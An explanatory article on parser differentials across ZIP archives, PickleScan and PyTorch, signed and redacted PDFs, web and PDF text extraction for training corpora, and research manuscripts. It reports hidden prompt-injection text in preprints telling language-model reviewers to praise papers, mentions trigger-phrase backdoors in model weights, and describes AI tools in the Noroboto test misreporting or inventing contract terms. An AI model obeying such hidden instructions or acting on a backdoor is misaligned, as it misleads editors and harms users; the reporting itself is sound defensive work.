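Such disagreements are very common among ZIP programs. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 ZIP parsers in 19 programming languages, using a program that generates unusual archives and compares the results. The study found 14 types of ambiguity, ten of them new. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of parsers, 1,221 disagreed on at least one type. The archives were designed to expose disagreements, so this figure does not mean that ordinary archives often cause trouble.

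The researchers also demonstrated attacks that used these ambiguities to get past email security filters, change the apparent contents of Office documents, which are ZIP archives, and impersonate Visual Studio Code extensions. The companies behind Gmail and two other email services paid rewards for the reports. Developers of Go, LibreOffice and the Java framework Spring Boot each issued a formal notice of a security flaw.

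The two Android parsers that disagreed about app packages were also ZIP readers, one in Java and the other in C++, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB2014 paper* (2015).

### How the Python Package Index responded

The Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python programmers get their packages, announced on 7 August 2025 that it had started rejecting ambiguous archives at upload. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) lists the reasons for rejection, including duplicate file names, differences between the archive's two lists of files, and extra data after the end of the archive. Neither PyPI nor Astral found any sign that attackers had used the flaws through the index.

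A strict rule like this could have blocked many legitimate packages, so the maintainers first checked the 15,000 most downloaded projects. Of the 13,468 that published packages in the ZIP-based format, only eight had problems. Astral found three packages with ZIP errors in its review and judged all three to be innocent mistakes. The most downloaded projects have experienced maintainers, and PyPI notes that less popular ones have more errors. Larson reports that rejections rose in the weeks after the change but caused no major disruption.

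Python packages also contain a third list, RECORD, which names every file in the package. The packaging standard requires installers to stop if the archive does not match RECORD, but Larson found that no popular installer did so. Some existing packages had faulty lists, so an installer that began enforcing the rule would have rejected packages that other installers accepted. PyPI first emailed warnings to maintainers and announced that it would reject new packages with mismatches from 1 February 2026.

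Larson argues that a package index is a good place to enforce such rules, because one change protects everyone who downloads from it, whichever installer they use. Changing the standard or every installer can take months. The change does not protect people who download packages from elsewhere, and Astral advises companies that use other indexes to check the archives they download.

### PickleScan and PyTorch

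The same kind of disagreement has affected AI models. Developers often download trained models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. A download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, traditionally stores weights with pickle, a Python format for saving objects. It usually packs the pickle and the weights into a ZIP archive.

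A pickle is a series of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and these instructions can call almost any Python function. Loading a malicious model may therefore run an attacker's program, which could steal data or give the attacker continued access to the computer. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reports more than 200,000 public PyTorch models on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face checks uploads with several tools, including PickleScan. It examines the instructions without running them and looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. This works only if PickleScan finds the same instructions that PyTorch will run. In 2025, two security companies reported seven flaws in it, and five of them involved the way the two programs read files:

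| Reported by | PickleScan | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | Stopped if the archive's two lists gave different names for a file | Loaded the model |
| Sonatype | Failed if certain settings in the archive were wrong | Loaded the model |
| Sonatype | Used file extensions to decide which files in the archive to scan | Also loaded pickles with other extensions |
| JFrog | Stopped if a checksum, a number for detecting damaged data, was wrong | Ignored the checksum |
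| JFrog | Used the file's extension to choose a parser, which could fail | Identified the format from the contents |

The other two flaws were gaps in PickleScan's list of dangerous functions, not parser differentials. In both, PickleScan read the instructions correctly but rated a function as less dangerous than it was.

Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* reports that version 0.0.23 fixed the four flaws the company found. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1945* (2025) dates one of them to 10 March. JFrog reported the three flaws it found on 29 June, and version 0.0.31 fixed them on 2 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* and JFrog itself both call these three "zero-day" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws with no fix yet, but the fix was three months old when JFrog published its findings in December. Sonatype and JFrog showed that attackers could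 use the flaws to hide malicious code, but neither described a real attack that used them.

In four of the five file-reading flaws, PickleScan produced an error instead of declaring the model safe. A company that blocks every model it cannot scan would have been protected, but one that blocks only models with a warning would have let these models through. JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails, whatever the reason.

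That policy has a drawback, because scans also fail on models that may be harmless. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a new scanner, identified 685 pickle-based models that had no valid scan result from Hugging Face. A missing result is not evidence that a model is malicious, though some of these might be. The study also found 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. *Beyond F1* (2026) therefore measures how often scanners finish a scan, as well as how accurate their verdicts are.

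Sonatype recommended that PickleScan accept minor inconsistencies in archives and scan what it could. PyPI can take the opposite approach and refuse ambiguous archives because it controls what it publishes. PickleScan cannot stop PyTorch from accepting a faulty archive, so it has to read that archive too. However, a more forgiving scanner could still repair an archive differently from PyTorch and examine the wrong files. Its developers would also have to keep up with every change in PyTorch's behaviour, as Carmony and colleagues found with versions of Adobe Reader.

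*DITTO* indicates that the problem persisted after the 2025 fixes. It cites research showing that scanners and the libraries that load pickles still looked for them in different places, and it uses seven such cases as tests.

Another solution is to put the check in the loader. PyTorch has a restricted mode that allows only a limited set of functions when it loads weights, and has used it by default since version 2.6. The same program applies the restriction and loads the file, so the check doesn't depend on a separate scanner reading the file the same way. The restriction still depends on PyTorch's code being correct, and users can turn it off for a model that needs other functions.

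### What safer model formats change

JFrog and Sonatype recommend replacing pickle with formats such as Safetensors, which stores the weights with their names and dimensions. A loader only has to copy the numbers into memory. The file contains no instructions to run, which removes the main danger of a pickle. If a scanner and a loader read a Safetensors file differently, the model might have the wrong weights, but that alone would not run an attacker's program.

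The loader, like an image viewer, could still contain a bug that a malformed file exploits. Some models also come with Python code that defines their structure or prepares their input, and that code can do anything a pickle can, even if the weights are stored in a safer format. Loading an untrusted pickle to convert it to a safer format also carries the original risk, so the conversion needs an isolated computer.

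A safer file format doesn't change what the model has learned. If someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, it will do so whether its weights are stored in a pickle or a Safetensors file. A file scanner would find nothing wrong, because the weights are valid numbers and the loader reads them correctly. Finding such behaviour requires testing the model itself.

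## Signed, redacted and disputed documents as evidence

Courts, companies and public authorities use hashes and digital signatures to show that a document is genuine. These can show that certain bytes have not changed, but they do not determine what text a person or program reads from those bytes.

### What a hash and a signature establish

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash. The same bytes always give the same hash, and a good function makes it impractical to find two different files with the same hash. The older function SHA-1 no longer meets this standard, because in 2017 Marc Stevens and colleagues made two PDFs with different content and the same SHA-1 hash.

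To sign a file, the signer's software calculates a hash of the file's bytes and processes it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key, which a certificate links to the signer's name. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those bytes and that the bytes haven't changed since. It doesn't show which program the signer used to read the document or what that program displayed.

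Popescu (2012), in *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents*, demonstrated an attack on digital signatures using a polyglot, a file that was both a PDF and a TIFF image. The victim read the PDF and signed it. The attacker then changed the file's extension so that it opened as the image, which showed different content. The signature remained valid because the bits in the file had not changed.

A PDF stores the signature inside the file it protects, so the signature cannot cover itself. The file therefore records which range of bytes the signature covers. The European standard PAdES requires this range to include the whole file except the signature, as the PDF Association, an industry group, pointed out in response to research on signature flaws.

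A PDF signature covers the file as it was at signing. PDF software can add later changes to the end of the file as an incremental update, so a second person can sign a contract without invalidating the first signature. The first signature then covers only part of the file, but a viewer displays the page with all the additions.

| Result of the check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
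| Two files have the same hash | They contain the same bytes | What text each program takes from them |
| A valid signature covers the whole file | Someone with the key signed these bytes | What the signer saw |
| A valid signature covers only the earlier part | That part has not changed | What the signer saw, and whether the additions change the page |

### Shadow attacks on signed PDFs

A PDF viewer has to check whether additions to a signed file are legitimate. In 2019 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed that malformed additions could change the displayed page in several viewers without invalidating the signature. Developers responded by checking for malformed additions and listing elements that additions must not contain.

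In *Shadow Attacks*, Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021) got past these defences with well-formed updates that viewers treated as harmless. The attacker needs access to the document before and after signing. The attacker first prepares a file with a second version of some content, which viewers do not display. The signer sees the harmless version and signs the file. The attacker then adds an update that makes viewers display the hidden version. In one example, the signer approves a message about a reward and the recipient reads "You are fired. Get out immediately".

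This gives the attacker less freedom than the 2019 attacks did, because the false content must already be in the file when the signer approves it. But many people have the necessary access. Employees often prepare contracts for a manager to sign, and one member of a consortium usually produces the final version for the others.

The signature check and the display use different parts of the same file. The check confirms that the signed range is unchanged, while the renderer draws the latest version of the page. Extracted text can also differ from what the page shows. In one form of the attack, the page showed the attacker's content, but copying the text produced the original. A language model given only the extracted text could report what the signer had approved while a person saw the attacker's content on the screen.

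Mainka and colleagues tested 29 PDF applications on Windows, macOS and Linux:

| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| At least one attack changed the page without any warning | 16 |
| The application gave the same warning for an attack as for a legitimate change | 10 |
| No attack worked | 3 |

The 16 PDF viewers included Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader, and 12 of them were vulnerable to all three types of attack. The ten viewers in the middle row of the table warned the user, but they gave the same warning when someone had only added a second signature. A user who often received contracts with several signatures would have learned to ignore it.

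The result could also depend on the operating system. Three applications reported an invalid signature on macOS after any update to the document, but on Windows they reported a valid one, sometimes with a note that the document had changed. Two colleagues using the same application on different systems could therefore have disagreed about whether a contract's signature was valid.

The researchers reported the problem to the developers of all 26 affected applications through Germany's federal cybersecurity office. By 7 December 2020, about seven months later, developers had fixed 15 of them, and the other 11 remained vulnerable. Adobe and the makers of PDF Architect said their software now compared the document with and without the later update. LibreOffice's developers agreed to treat a signature as invalid if an update changed the content, even when the signed bytes were intact.

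Portail Qualité's *New attacks on electronic signature systems for PDF*, guidance from a public authority in Luxembourg, advises signing services to remove hidden or changeable content before the signer sees the document, which they can do by converting it to PDF/A, a version of PDF for long-term storage. It also advises them to show the signer the file again after signing. Under the guidance, services that check signatures should state which bytes each signature covers and report every unsigned addition, even one that seems harmless.

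### Why signature checkers still disagree

A checker could reject every file with additions after the signature, but this would also reject contracts with a second signature. The PDF Association's *PDF Signature Validation* (2020) acknowledges that no clear specification separates good changes from bad ones, and that Adobe's software sets the standard in practice.

PDF does let an author say which kinds of change are acceptable. The first signature in a document can be a certification signature, which sets one of three levels:

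| Level | Changes allowed after signing |
|---|---|
| 1 | None, except some data needed to check signatures later |
| 2 | Filling in forms and adding signatures |
| 3 | The same, plus comments and other annotations |

*Breaking the Specification* (2021) presented two kinds of attack that used permissions to add comments or signatures to a certified document. Some permitted comments, and the visible box that accompanies a new signature, can look like part of the page, so a recipient may read an attacker's addition as something the author certified.

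iText's *Attacks on PDF certification, and what you can do about them* partly defends the viewers. The PDF software company says that displaying such comments is intended behaviour, and advises authors never to use level 3 for a contract. It attributes the wider problem to the lack of precise rules for checking updates. Each developer interprets the levels differently and tries to tolerate files from other developers' software, which creates openings for attackers. Many viewers can display the version that the signer originally signed, and iText recommends that users compare it with the current page.

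The problem also affects honest documents. Parikh, Bochilo and Gaponenko (2025), in *Document Security & Authenticity*, describe cases from customers of the PDF software company Apryse. One signed file received three different verdicts:

| Program | Verdict |
|---|---|
| PDF viewers | Nobody had modified the document after signing |
| An online checking service | The signature was valid and the document was intact |
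| The customer's own program | The signature was authentic but did not cover the whole document |

Someone had added a timestamp and the data needed to check the signature in future, both of which the standards permit. The customer's program correctly reported that the signature did not cover these additions. The other two programs accepted the additions, which Parikh and colleagues also consider correct. Anyone who relies on that result is trusting that the program found every change that matters.

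In one case, viewers rejected a signature after someone added a timestamp that complied with the PAdES standard. A malformed entry elsewhere in the file was part of the cause, but Apryse also had to change its timestamps to work with the viewers. In a dispute, the other party can cite a false warning like this as evidence that the signature is invalid.

Parikh and colleagues propose a shared collection of example files with agreed verdicts. The PDF Association's *Digital Signature TWG at PDF Week* describes similar plans by its working group. Their talk in September 2025 still presented the meaning of "allowed changes" as unsettled, more than four years after the shadow attacks.

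Better signature checks would not help with unsigned documents. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) notes that most certificates people exchange today are unsigned, and proposes comparing a suspicious PDF with genuine ones from its supposed issuer.

### Black boxes over text that remained in the file

Redaction means removing confidential information from a document before releasing it. A black marker can do this on paper, but a black rectangle over a name in a PDF may leave the name in the file as ordinary text that anyone can select and copy. The person who prepared the document then sees a redacted page, while a search engine or language model receives the full text.

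Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, searched an archive of about ten million US federal court documents for redactions that left the text in the file under the boxes. They found 710 PDFs with such redactions. The exposed text came to about 140,000 words and included 6,541 names. Most documents in the archive have no redactions, so these figures do not give the share of redactions that fail.

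To find out why this happens, the researchers tested 11 redaction tools that an ordinary user might find through a web search. Two drew the box but left the text under it. Someone using either tool correctly could therefore have released confidential information.

The other tools removed the text, but the size of the gap and the position of the surrounding letters can still help someone guess a missing name, especially when there are few possible names. Converting the page to an image reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Bland and colleagues cite advice from the US National Security Agency to replace the confidential words in the original Word file before creating the PDF. They reported the exposed documents to the courts and informed the makers of the tools.

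Failed redactions received wide attention in December 2025, when the US Justice Department published files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Washington Examiner reported in *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* that readers were copying text from under the black boxes and pasting it into word processors. The newspaper recovered some of the text the same way.

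But *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025), published by the PDF Association, reports that the failure did not extend to the department's main release on 19 December, which contained 4,085 PDFs with 9,659 pages. In the files Wyatt examined, the black boxes were part of the page image, with no recoverable text underneath. In the news reports Wyatt checked, the recoverable text came from court exhibits that the department had released earlier.

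The two accounts are compatible, since the Examiner's example was also a government exhibit. Wyatt examined only a small random sample, so some files in the main release could still have faulty redactions. Wyatt also made only a cursory check of the 10,593 PDFs released later in December.

Many of the correctly redacted files contained page images with a layer of invisible OCR text, and the OCR was often poor. The first file in the release was a photograph of a handwritten sign, and most of its extracted text was wrong. A journalist who searched the files for a name, or asked a language model to do so, could miss a page where the name was clearly visible.

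The examination also showed that forensic tools can give different results for the same file. Wyatt used two common programs, tool A and tool B, to identify the PDF version of each of the 4,085 files. Tool A reported version 1.5 for 3,875 of them, but tool B reported it for only 267 and gave version 1.3 for nearly all the rest. Tool A was correct. Tool B had ignored changes that later updates to the files made to the version number. The version number rarely matters in a dispute, but an expert who reported tool B's results would have been wrong about more than 3,600 files. Wyatt concludes that an examiner should never trust a single tool.

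### Noroboto: Maryland on the page, Delaware in the answer

Tritium's 2026 Noroboto demonstration used a contract with remapped fonts, so the letters on the page did not match the underlying text. A person who opened the contract saw that Maryland law governed it, but every AI tool tested on the Word version reported Delaware law. Most also reported Delaware law when given the PDF.

The tools handled a completely scrambled contract better. Their text extraction returned nonsense, so the strongest models, working as agents that could run programs, rendered the document and read it with OCR. Some free models invented the content instead, and one named Google as the disclosing party. In the Delaware version, the extracted text was a normal contract, so the models had no such sign of a problem.

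A third contract was only partly scrambled. The scrambling hid the fact that a duty of confidentiality would also bind "successors and assigns", meaning people or companies that later take over a party's rights. When the researchers asked specifically about this, some tools, particularly the cheaper ones, gave the wrong answer for the Word version. A lawyer who asked a precise question could therefore still have missed the clause.

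Tritium suggests that agents avoid OCR when the extracted text looks reasonable, because rendering takes more computation. This explanation fits the results, but the company doesn't say how many tools it tested or how often it repeated each question. It also sells legal software, so it has a commercial interest in showing weaknesses in other products and promoting its own.

That solution is a font check similar to the one from *PDF Mirage*. The program draws a test string of 80 letters and digits in the embedded font and reads the result with OCR. It then counts the single-character changes needed to turn the OCR result into the expected string. With d for the number of changes, the score is:

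accuracy = 1 − d/80

A normal font should score 1, and Tritium treats any lower score as a sign that the font may be deceptive. If a font swaps capital M and D, which each occur once in the string, and OCR reads everything else correctly, the score is 1 − 2/80, or 0.975. In Tritium's tests, an ordinary font scored 1 and a font with M and D swapped scored less.

Two fonts are not enough to show how the check would perform on real contracts. One ordinary OCR error would also reduce the score. Tritium acknowledges that the check cannot guarantee detection. The test string has no punctuation, currency signs or accented letters. PDF software often embeds only the characters a document uses, so a legitimate font may lack some of the 80 test characters. A practical version would need to test the characters that occur in the contract.

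### The Xerox scanner fault

A font check relies on the drawn page being correct, but a scanned image can itself be wrong. In August 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel disclosed that some Xerox office machines were changing numbers in scanned documents. On one building plan, the scan changed the labelled areas of two rooms from 21.11 and 17.42 square metres to 14.13, the area of a third room. Text recognition (OCR) was switched off, so it could not have caused the error.

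The cause was a compression method called JBIG2. To reduce a scan's file size, it can store one picture of a character and reuse it wherever a similar shape appears. If the software treats a 6 and an 8 as the same shape, one replaces the other. The wrong digit is as sharp as the rest of the page, so a reader has no reason to suspect it.

Xerox at first said that digits in scans could change at a lower-quality setting and that its machines warned users about this. Kriesel then showed that digits could also change at higher settings. Xerox confirmed a software fault and released updates. German and Swiss authorities later ruled out JBIG2 compression for archived documents.

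The scan showed a different number from the paper, but this was not a parser differential, because a person and an OCR program would both read the same wrong number in the scan. A hash calculated after scanning would not reveal the error, because it would only show that the scan had not changed since then. Anyone who destroyed the paper after scanning would also have lost the evidence needed to correct the number.

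### What the US rules require

The US Federal Rules of Evidence deal separately with whether a document is genuine and how a party may prove its contents. Under Rule 901, the party offering a document must provide enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. This is a fairly low requirement. The judge decides whether a jury could reasonably find the document genuine, and the other side can still argue that it isn't.

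Rule 901 also gives examples of sufficient evidence, such as evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. That could include testimony about how a program extracted text from a contract.

Rule 902 lists items that need no witness in court to prove they are genuine. Rule 902(14), in force since December 2017, covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A qualified person must certify that a process of digital identification authenticated the copy. The drafting committee explained that this ordinarily means comparing hashes. It also noted that the certificate establishes only authenticity, so the other side can still object on other grounds, such as relevance.

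Rule 1002 generally requires the original of a writing to prove its content. For electronic information, Rule 1001(d) defines an original as "any printout — or other output readable by sight — if it accurately reflects the information". A file can therefore have many originals, including printouts from different computers. Rule 1003 also allows duplicates, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the duplicate would be unfair.

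### Electronic signatures in European Union law

In the European Union, the eIDAS Regulation governs electronic signatures. A qualified electronic signature, which must meet strict technical requirements, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. All member states must recognise it, as Portail Qualité explains. The regulation also bars courts from refusing an electronic document as evidence just because it is electronic.

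eIDAS does consider what the signer sees. A device for creating qualified signatures must not change the data or prevent the signer from seeing it before signing. To confirm a qualified signature, the checking process must establish, among other things, that nobody has compromised the integrity of the signed data. These requirements don't say which viewer should display the document, or what happens if two viewers show different text. Portail Qualité says it is of the utmost importance that the signer sees a faithful representation of the document, and its technical advice is meant to achieve this.

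### How the rules might apply to conflicting views

Suppose two companies sign the Noroboto contract and later disagree about which state's law applies. A certificate under Rule 902(14) could establish that both have the same file, which would settle any argument about substitution. But one company could still offer a printout of the page with "Maryland", and the other a printout of the extracted text with "Delaware".

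Both printouts are readable by sight, so the question under Rule 1001(d) would be which one accurately reflects the information in the file. The rule does not define "the information", which could mean the stored characters or the page they produce. For a contract that people read and signed, the page seems the better interpretation because it is better evidence of what they agreed to, though this is an inference from the purpose of a contract, not from the text of the rule.

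The answer might be different if both companies had agreed to let software process the contract, or if one had created the misleading font. In the second case, the extracted text could be important evidence of deception even if it did not change the contract's terms. The court could admit both versions and decide what each proves.

Spreadsheets are harder because the stored content can matter as much as the display. If a cell stores 1,000,000 but shows $1,000, the printed sheet is good evidence of what a manager saw before approving a payment, but the stored number may be better evidence of what the accounting software used. Either could accurately reflect some of the information in the file, depending on what a party wants to prove.

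No published decision appears to have settled which version counts when a person and a program read different text in the same file. In *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Co.* (2007), a federal court in Maryland discussed hashes and metadata as ways to authenticate electronic evidence. The parties had submitted emails without authenticating them, and the court did not have to choose between two readings of one file.

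*Williams v. Sprint/United Management Co.* (2005), an age discrimination case, comes closer to the problem, though the dispute concerned the exchange of evidence before trial. The employer had removed metadata from spreadsheets about layoffs and locked some of their cells. The federal court in Kansas ordered it to provide unlocked versions and most of the metadata. The court accepted that a spreadsheet can contain relevant information that a printed or locked copy does not show. The Barclays lawyers also had to go to court after accidentally revealing hidden spreadsheet rows in 2008, but that dispute was about which contracts Barclays had meant to buy.

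In a dispute like the one over Maryland and Delaware, the companies would need to keep the original file, because a printout doesn't show the word "Delaware" and the extracted text doesn't include the font. With the file, an expert can reproduce both versions and explain the difference. To show what an AI tool received at the time, a company would also need a record of the extracted text, because the extraction software may have changed since.

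## Training data and research papers: errors and hidden text that pass through extraction

Anyone who doubts the extracted text of a contract can check it against the original file. This is much harder once extracted text has become training data for a language model, because any error is mixed with text from millions of other documents and the model doesn't store the source of each phrase.

### From a page to a training corpus

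Developers train language models on a corpus, a large collection of text. Many public corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages and other files that anyone can download. Suppose its crawler collects a web page with a table of boiling points and a scan of a 1950s research paper in two columns. Both go through five steps:

| Step | What happens | How the result can depart from what a person sees |
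|---|---|---|
| Collection | A crawler saves the bytes | The end of a large file may be missing, as may fonts and style rules that a page loads separately |
| Extraction or OCR | Software turns the bytes into plain text | Columns can merge, tables can lose their structure and hidden text can appear |
| Filtering | Rules or a small model discard text that looks poor | A good page disappears if its extracted text is bad |
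| Removal of duplicates | Software keeps one of several similar texts | The remaining copy may be the one with an error |
| Tokenisation | A tokenizer turns the text into numbers | Invisible characters can become part of the model's input |

Extraction discards most of the layout that a person sees. In a browser, each boiling point appears beside its substance, and a person reads a paper's left column before the right one. Later steps receive only the extracted text. A filter can reject gibberish, but it usually passes an error that resembles normal English because it can't compare the text with the original page.

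### PDFs that the crawler cut short

PDFs have become a major source of training text. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) explains that the company turned to them after it had effectively exhausted Common Crawl's web pages. The resulting corpus has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents.

Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the effect on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl whose complete originals are in a public collection. The limit truncated 23% of the PDFs, but those files held 63% of the text, because long documents are more likely to exceed the limit.

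Foppiano, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, then cut the originals at the same point and gave them to two common PDF engines. The results cover the 1.2 million files that both engines processed:

| | MuPDF | PDFium |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text recovered | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| Cut files that failed to open | 1.1% | 96.7% |
| Cut files that gave no text | 72.4% | 96.8% |

The engines' totals differed by less than 2% on the complete versions of the same files. A PDF normally has its index near the end, so truncating the file removes it. MuPDF rebuilds the index and opens the file, but the pages the index lists are often in the missing part. PDFium rejects most of the files. A developer who counts opened files as successes would record a 98.9% success rate with MuPDF, although nearly three-quarters of the files contributed nothing.

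Foppiano estimates that a corpus builder who relied on either engine would have lost between 55% and 62% of the collection's text. Common Crawl now keeps up to five mebibytes of each file, but files above that limit hold 30% of the text in the 2021 collection. Hugging Face recovered 53.5% of its truncated files by downloading the originals again, which works only if they are still online. Foppiano counted words without checking them, so some of the text that MuPDF recovered could be wrong.

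Corpus builders also have to decide which PDFs need OCR. Hugging Face sent 368.8 million of 1.29 billion files to OCR, according to Foppiano. The classifier that chose them had an F1 score of 0.71 for files that needed OCR, so it made many mistakes.

A file can have a useless text layer. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports 282 PDFs with corrupt text layers in one collection of books. The developers checked for corruption separately, because a program that looks only for the presence of text would have skipped OCR on those files. For Slovene, *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes old OCR text with so many errors that the developers ran OCR again and had a language model clean up the output. A language model can repair broken words, but it can also replace a rare correct word with a common wrong one. Tamil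 and Slovene have little text online, so developers can't easily discard doubtful documents.

Newer tools read the page image with a vision-language model. *olmOCR* describes a free one that aims to return text in the order a person would read it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports running two recent document-reading programs on tens of millions of PDFs, then applying rules to remove repeated passages and other extraction noise.

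### Web extractors and the models trained on their output

A web page extractor has to separate the main text from menus and advertisements. Most large open corpora use a single extractor for every page. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran three popular extractors on the same part of Common Crawl, then applied the same filtering and duplicate removal to each output. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one.

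The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on each version. In a separate experiment, they took pages with data tables and made them a fifth of the training data:

| Extractor | Tokens left after filtering | Score on general language tasks | Score on questions about tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 193 billion | 42.6 | 11.9 |
| trafilatura | 135 billion | 41.9 | 3.7 |
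| jusText | 124 billion | 41.2 | 1.6 |

The general scores are too close to rank the extractors. Most results for large models come from single runs, and when Li and colleagues retrained smaller models, the scores typically varied by about a point. The differences on tables are much larger. jusText usually removes tables, and trafilatura can lose the contents of cells. resiliparse keeps the cells but sometimes merges columns, so even the best of the three could attach a boiling point to the wrong substance. A model trained without the table pages scored 1.1, so the pages were almost useless after jusText extracted them.

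Bad extraction can also make extra training data harmful. Li and colleagues added web pages with computer code to the final stage of a model's training. Without these pages, the model averaged 22.5 on programming tasks. Adding them raised the average to 25.0 with resiliparse and 24.0 with trafilatura, but lowered it to 21.4 with jusText, which often drops the code and keeps the text around it. The pages did not help models trained from scratch, whichever extractor the researchers used.

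Combining the three outputs gave up to 71% more text than the standard dataset, partly because the researchers also relaxed the quality filter for two extractors. After another round of deduplication, the gain was up to 58%. General scores stayed about the same, so most of the recovered pages seem to have been as useful as those a single extractor kept.

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the extractors' fixed rules with a small language model. Its program, MinerU-HTML, divides a page into blocks, and the model labels each one as main content or other material. The model can't invent text because it only selects blocks already on the page. Running it on every page would take too much computation, so the program runs it on one page from each group with the same layout and turns the labels into rules for the rest. Only 0.4% of pages then need the model, but a wrong label can affect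 thousands of pages.

The researchers compared it with trafilatura on two Common Crawl snapshots from 2023:

| Measure | MinerU-HTML | trafilatura |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of extracted code (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of extracted formulas | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy of extracted tables | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Tokens left after identical filtering | 372 billion | 317 billion |
| Average accuracy of trained models on 13 tests | 50.82% | 49.74% |

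Ma and colleagues tested their own extractor, and the first three rows come from their own benchmark. On an outside collection of web pages, the extractor's overall score was only slightly higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.78. They also had a language model compare pairs of extractions, and it chose MinerU-HTML's in an estimated 72% of cases. But it usually chose the longer text, whichever program had extracted it, so the result may partly reflect a bias toward longer text. The trained models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, differed by about one percentage point, which is small enough that chance could explain some of it. The full AICC corpus, which uses newer crawls, has 7.3 trillion tokens.

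These studies measure how useful the extracted text is for training. A high score doesn't guarantee that the text matches the displayed page, since a model could do well on all 13 tests even if it had learned a few false phrases.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have come from such an error. The technique does not exist, but researchers have published papers that claim to have used it. Scanning electron microscopy, which has a similar name, is a common way to photograph very small structures.

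A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper and commented on it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, searched for the phrase and found more examples, mostly in papers with authors from Iran. He suggested that it came from a two-column article published in 1959, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about withdrawn research. In that article, "vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right one, so software that read straight across the page would join them.

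*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports the same kind of merged text in two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. It also describes a second possible origin in Farsi, where the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the false phrase in English captions and abstracts.

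To find out whether language models had learned the false phrase, the researchers gave several models passages from the 1950s papers and recorded how the models continued them. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most likely continuations from a GPT-3.5 model all contained it. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it.

The evidence is stronger for some links in this history than for others:

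| Link | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Digitisation merged the columns | The words are side by side in the original, and the digitised text joins them | Which digital copies reached training data |
| Translation produced the same phrase | The Farsi words differ by one dot | Whether the authors of the Iranian papers made this mistake |
| Language models learned the phrase | GPT-3 and later models produced it | Whether they learned it from the merged text, the Iranian papers or both |
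| Common Crawl was the source | A comparison of what is known about the models' training data | Snoswell and colleagues call it only the "most likely" route |
| Models spread the phrase to new papers | It became more common in the 2020s | Whether any particular author got it from a model |

GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text, so the difference between them may not come only from the training data. The last link is the weakest, because authors could have copied the phrase from each other or repeated the translation error. Retraction Watch describes the phrase as a sign of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research papers for sale, and one of the affected papers matched an advertisement offering authorship.

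If the columns did merge, as the evidence suggests, this was a parser differential with no attacker. The extraction error may account for only part of the harm, because the translation error alone could have put the phrase into the literature.

Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in April 2025. Springer Nature retracted one in 2024, citing several other problems as well, and another publisher changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended its use in a paper about cellulose made by bacteria, calling it a short way to describe electron microscopy of vegetative structures, but later issued a correction.

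A filter could remove every document that contains the phrase from future training data, but it would also remove the articles that explain the mistake, and this approach works only for errors that somebody has already found. Most merged columns produce nonsense that a filter or a reader may catch, but this one happened to produce a phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique.

### Instructions to reviewers hidden in manuscripts

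Some authors have deliberately hidden text in research papers. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers published online before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were about computer science. The instructions told language models to give a positive review or to leave out weaknesses. They were in white or extremely small type, so a reviewer reading the page would not notice them, but anyone who searched the extracted text could find them. Other journalists found more, bringing the total to dozens. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported that such prompts had also appeared in published papers.

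The authors disagreed about whether this was acceptable. A co-author in South Korea called the instruction inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. A co-author in Japan defended it as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI where the rules forbid it. Asking for an unusual but neutral word would have exposed such reviewers just as well, whereas asking for praise also benefits the author if nobody notices.

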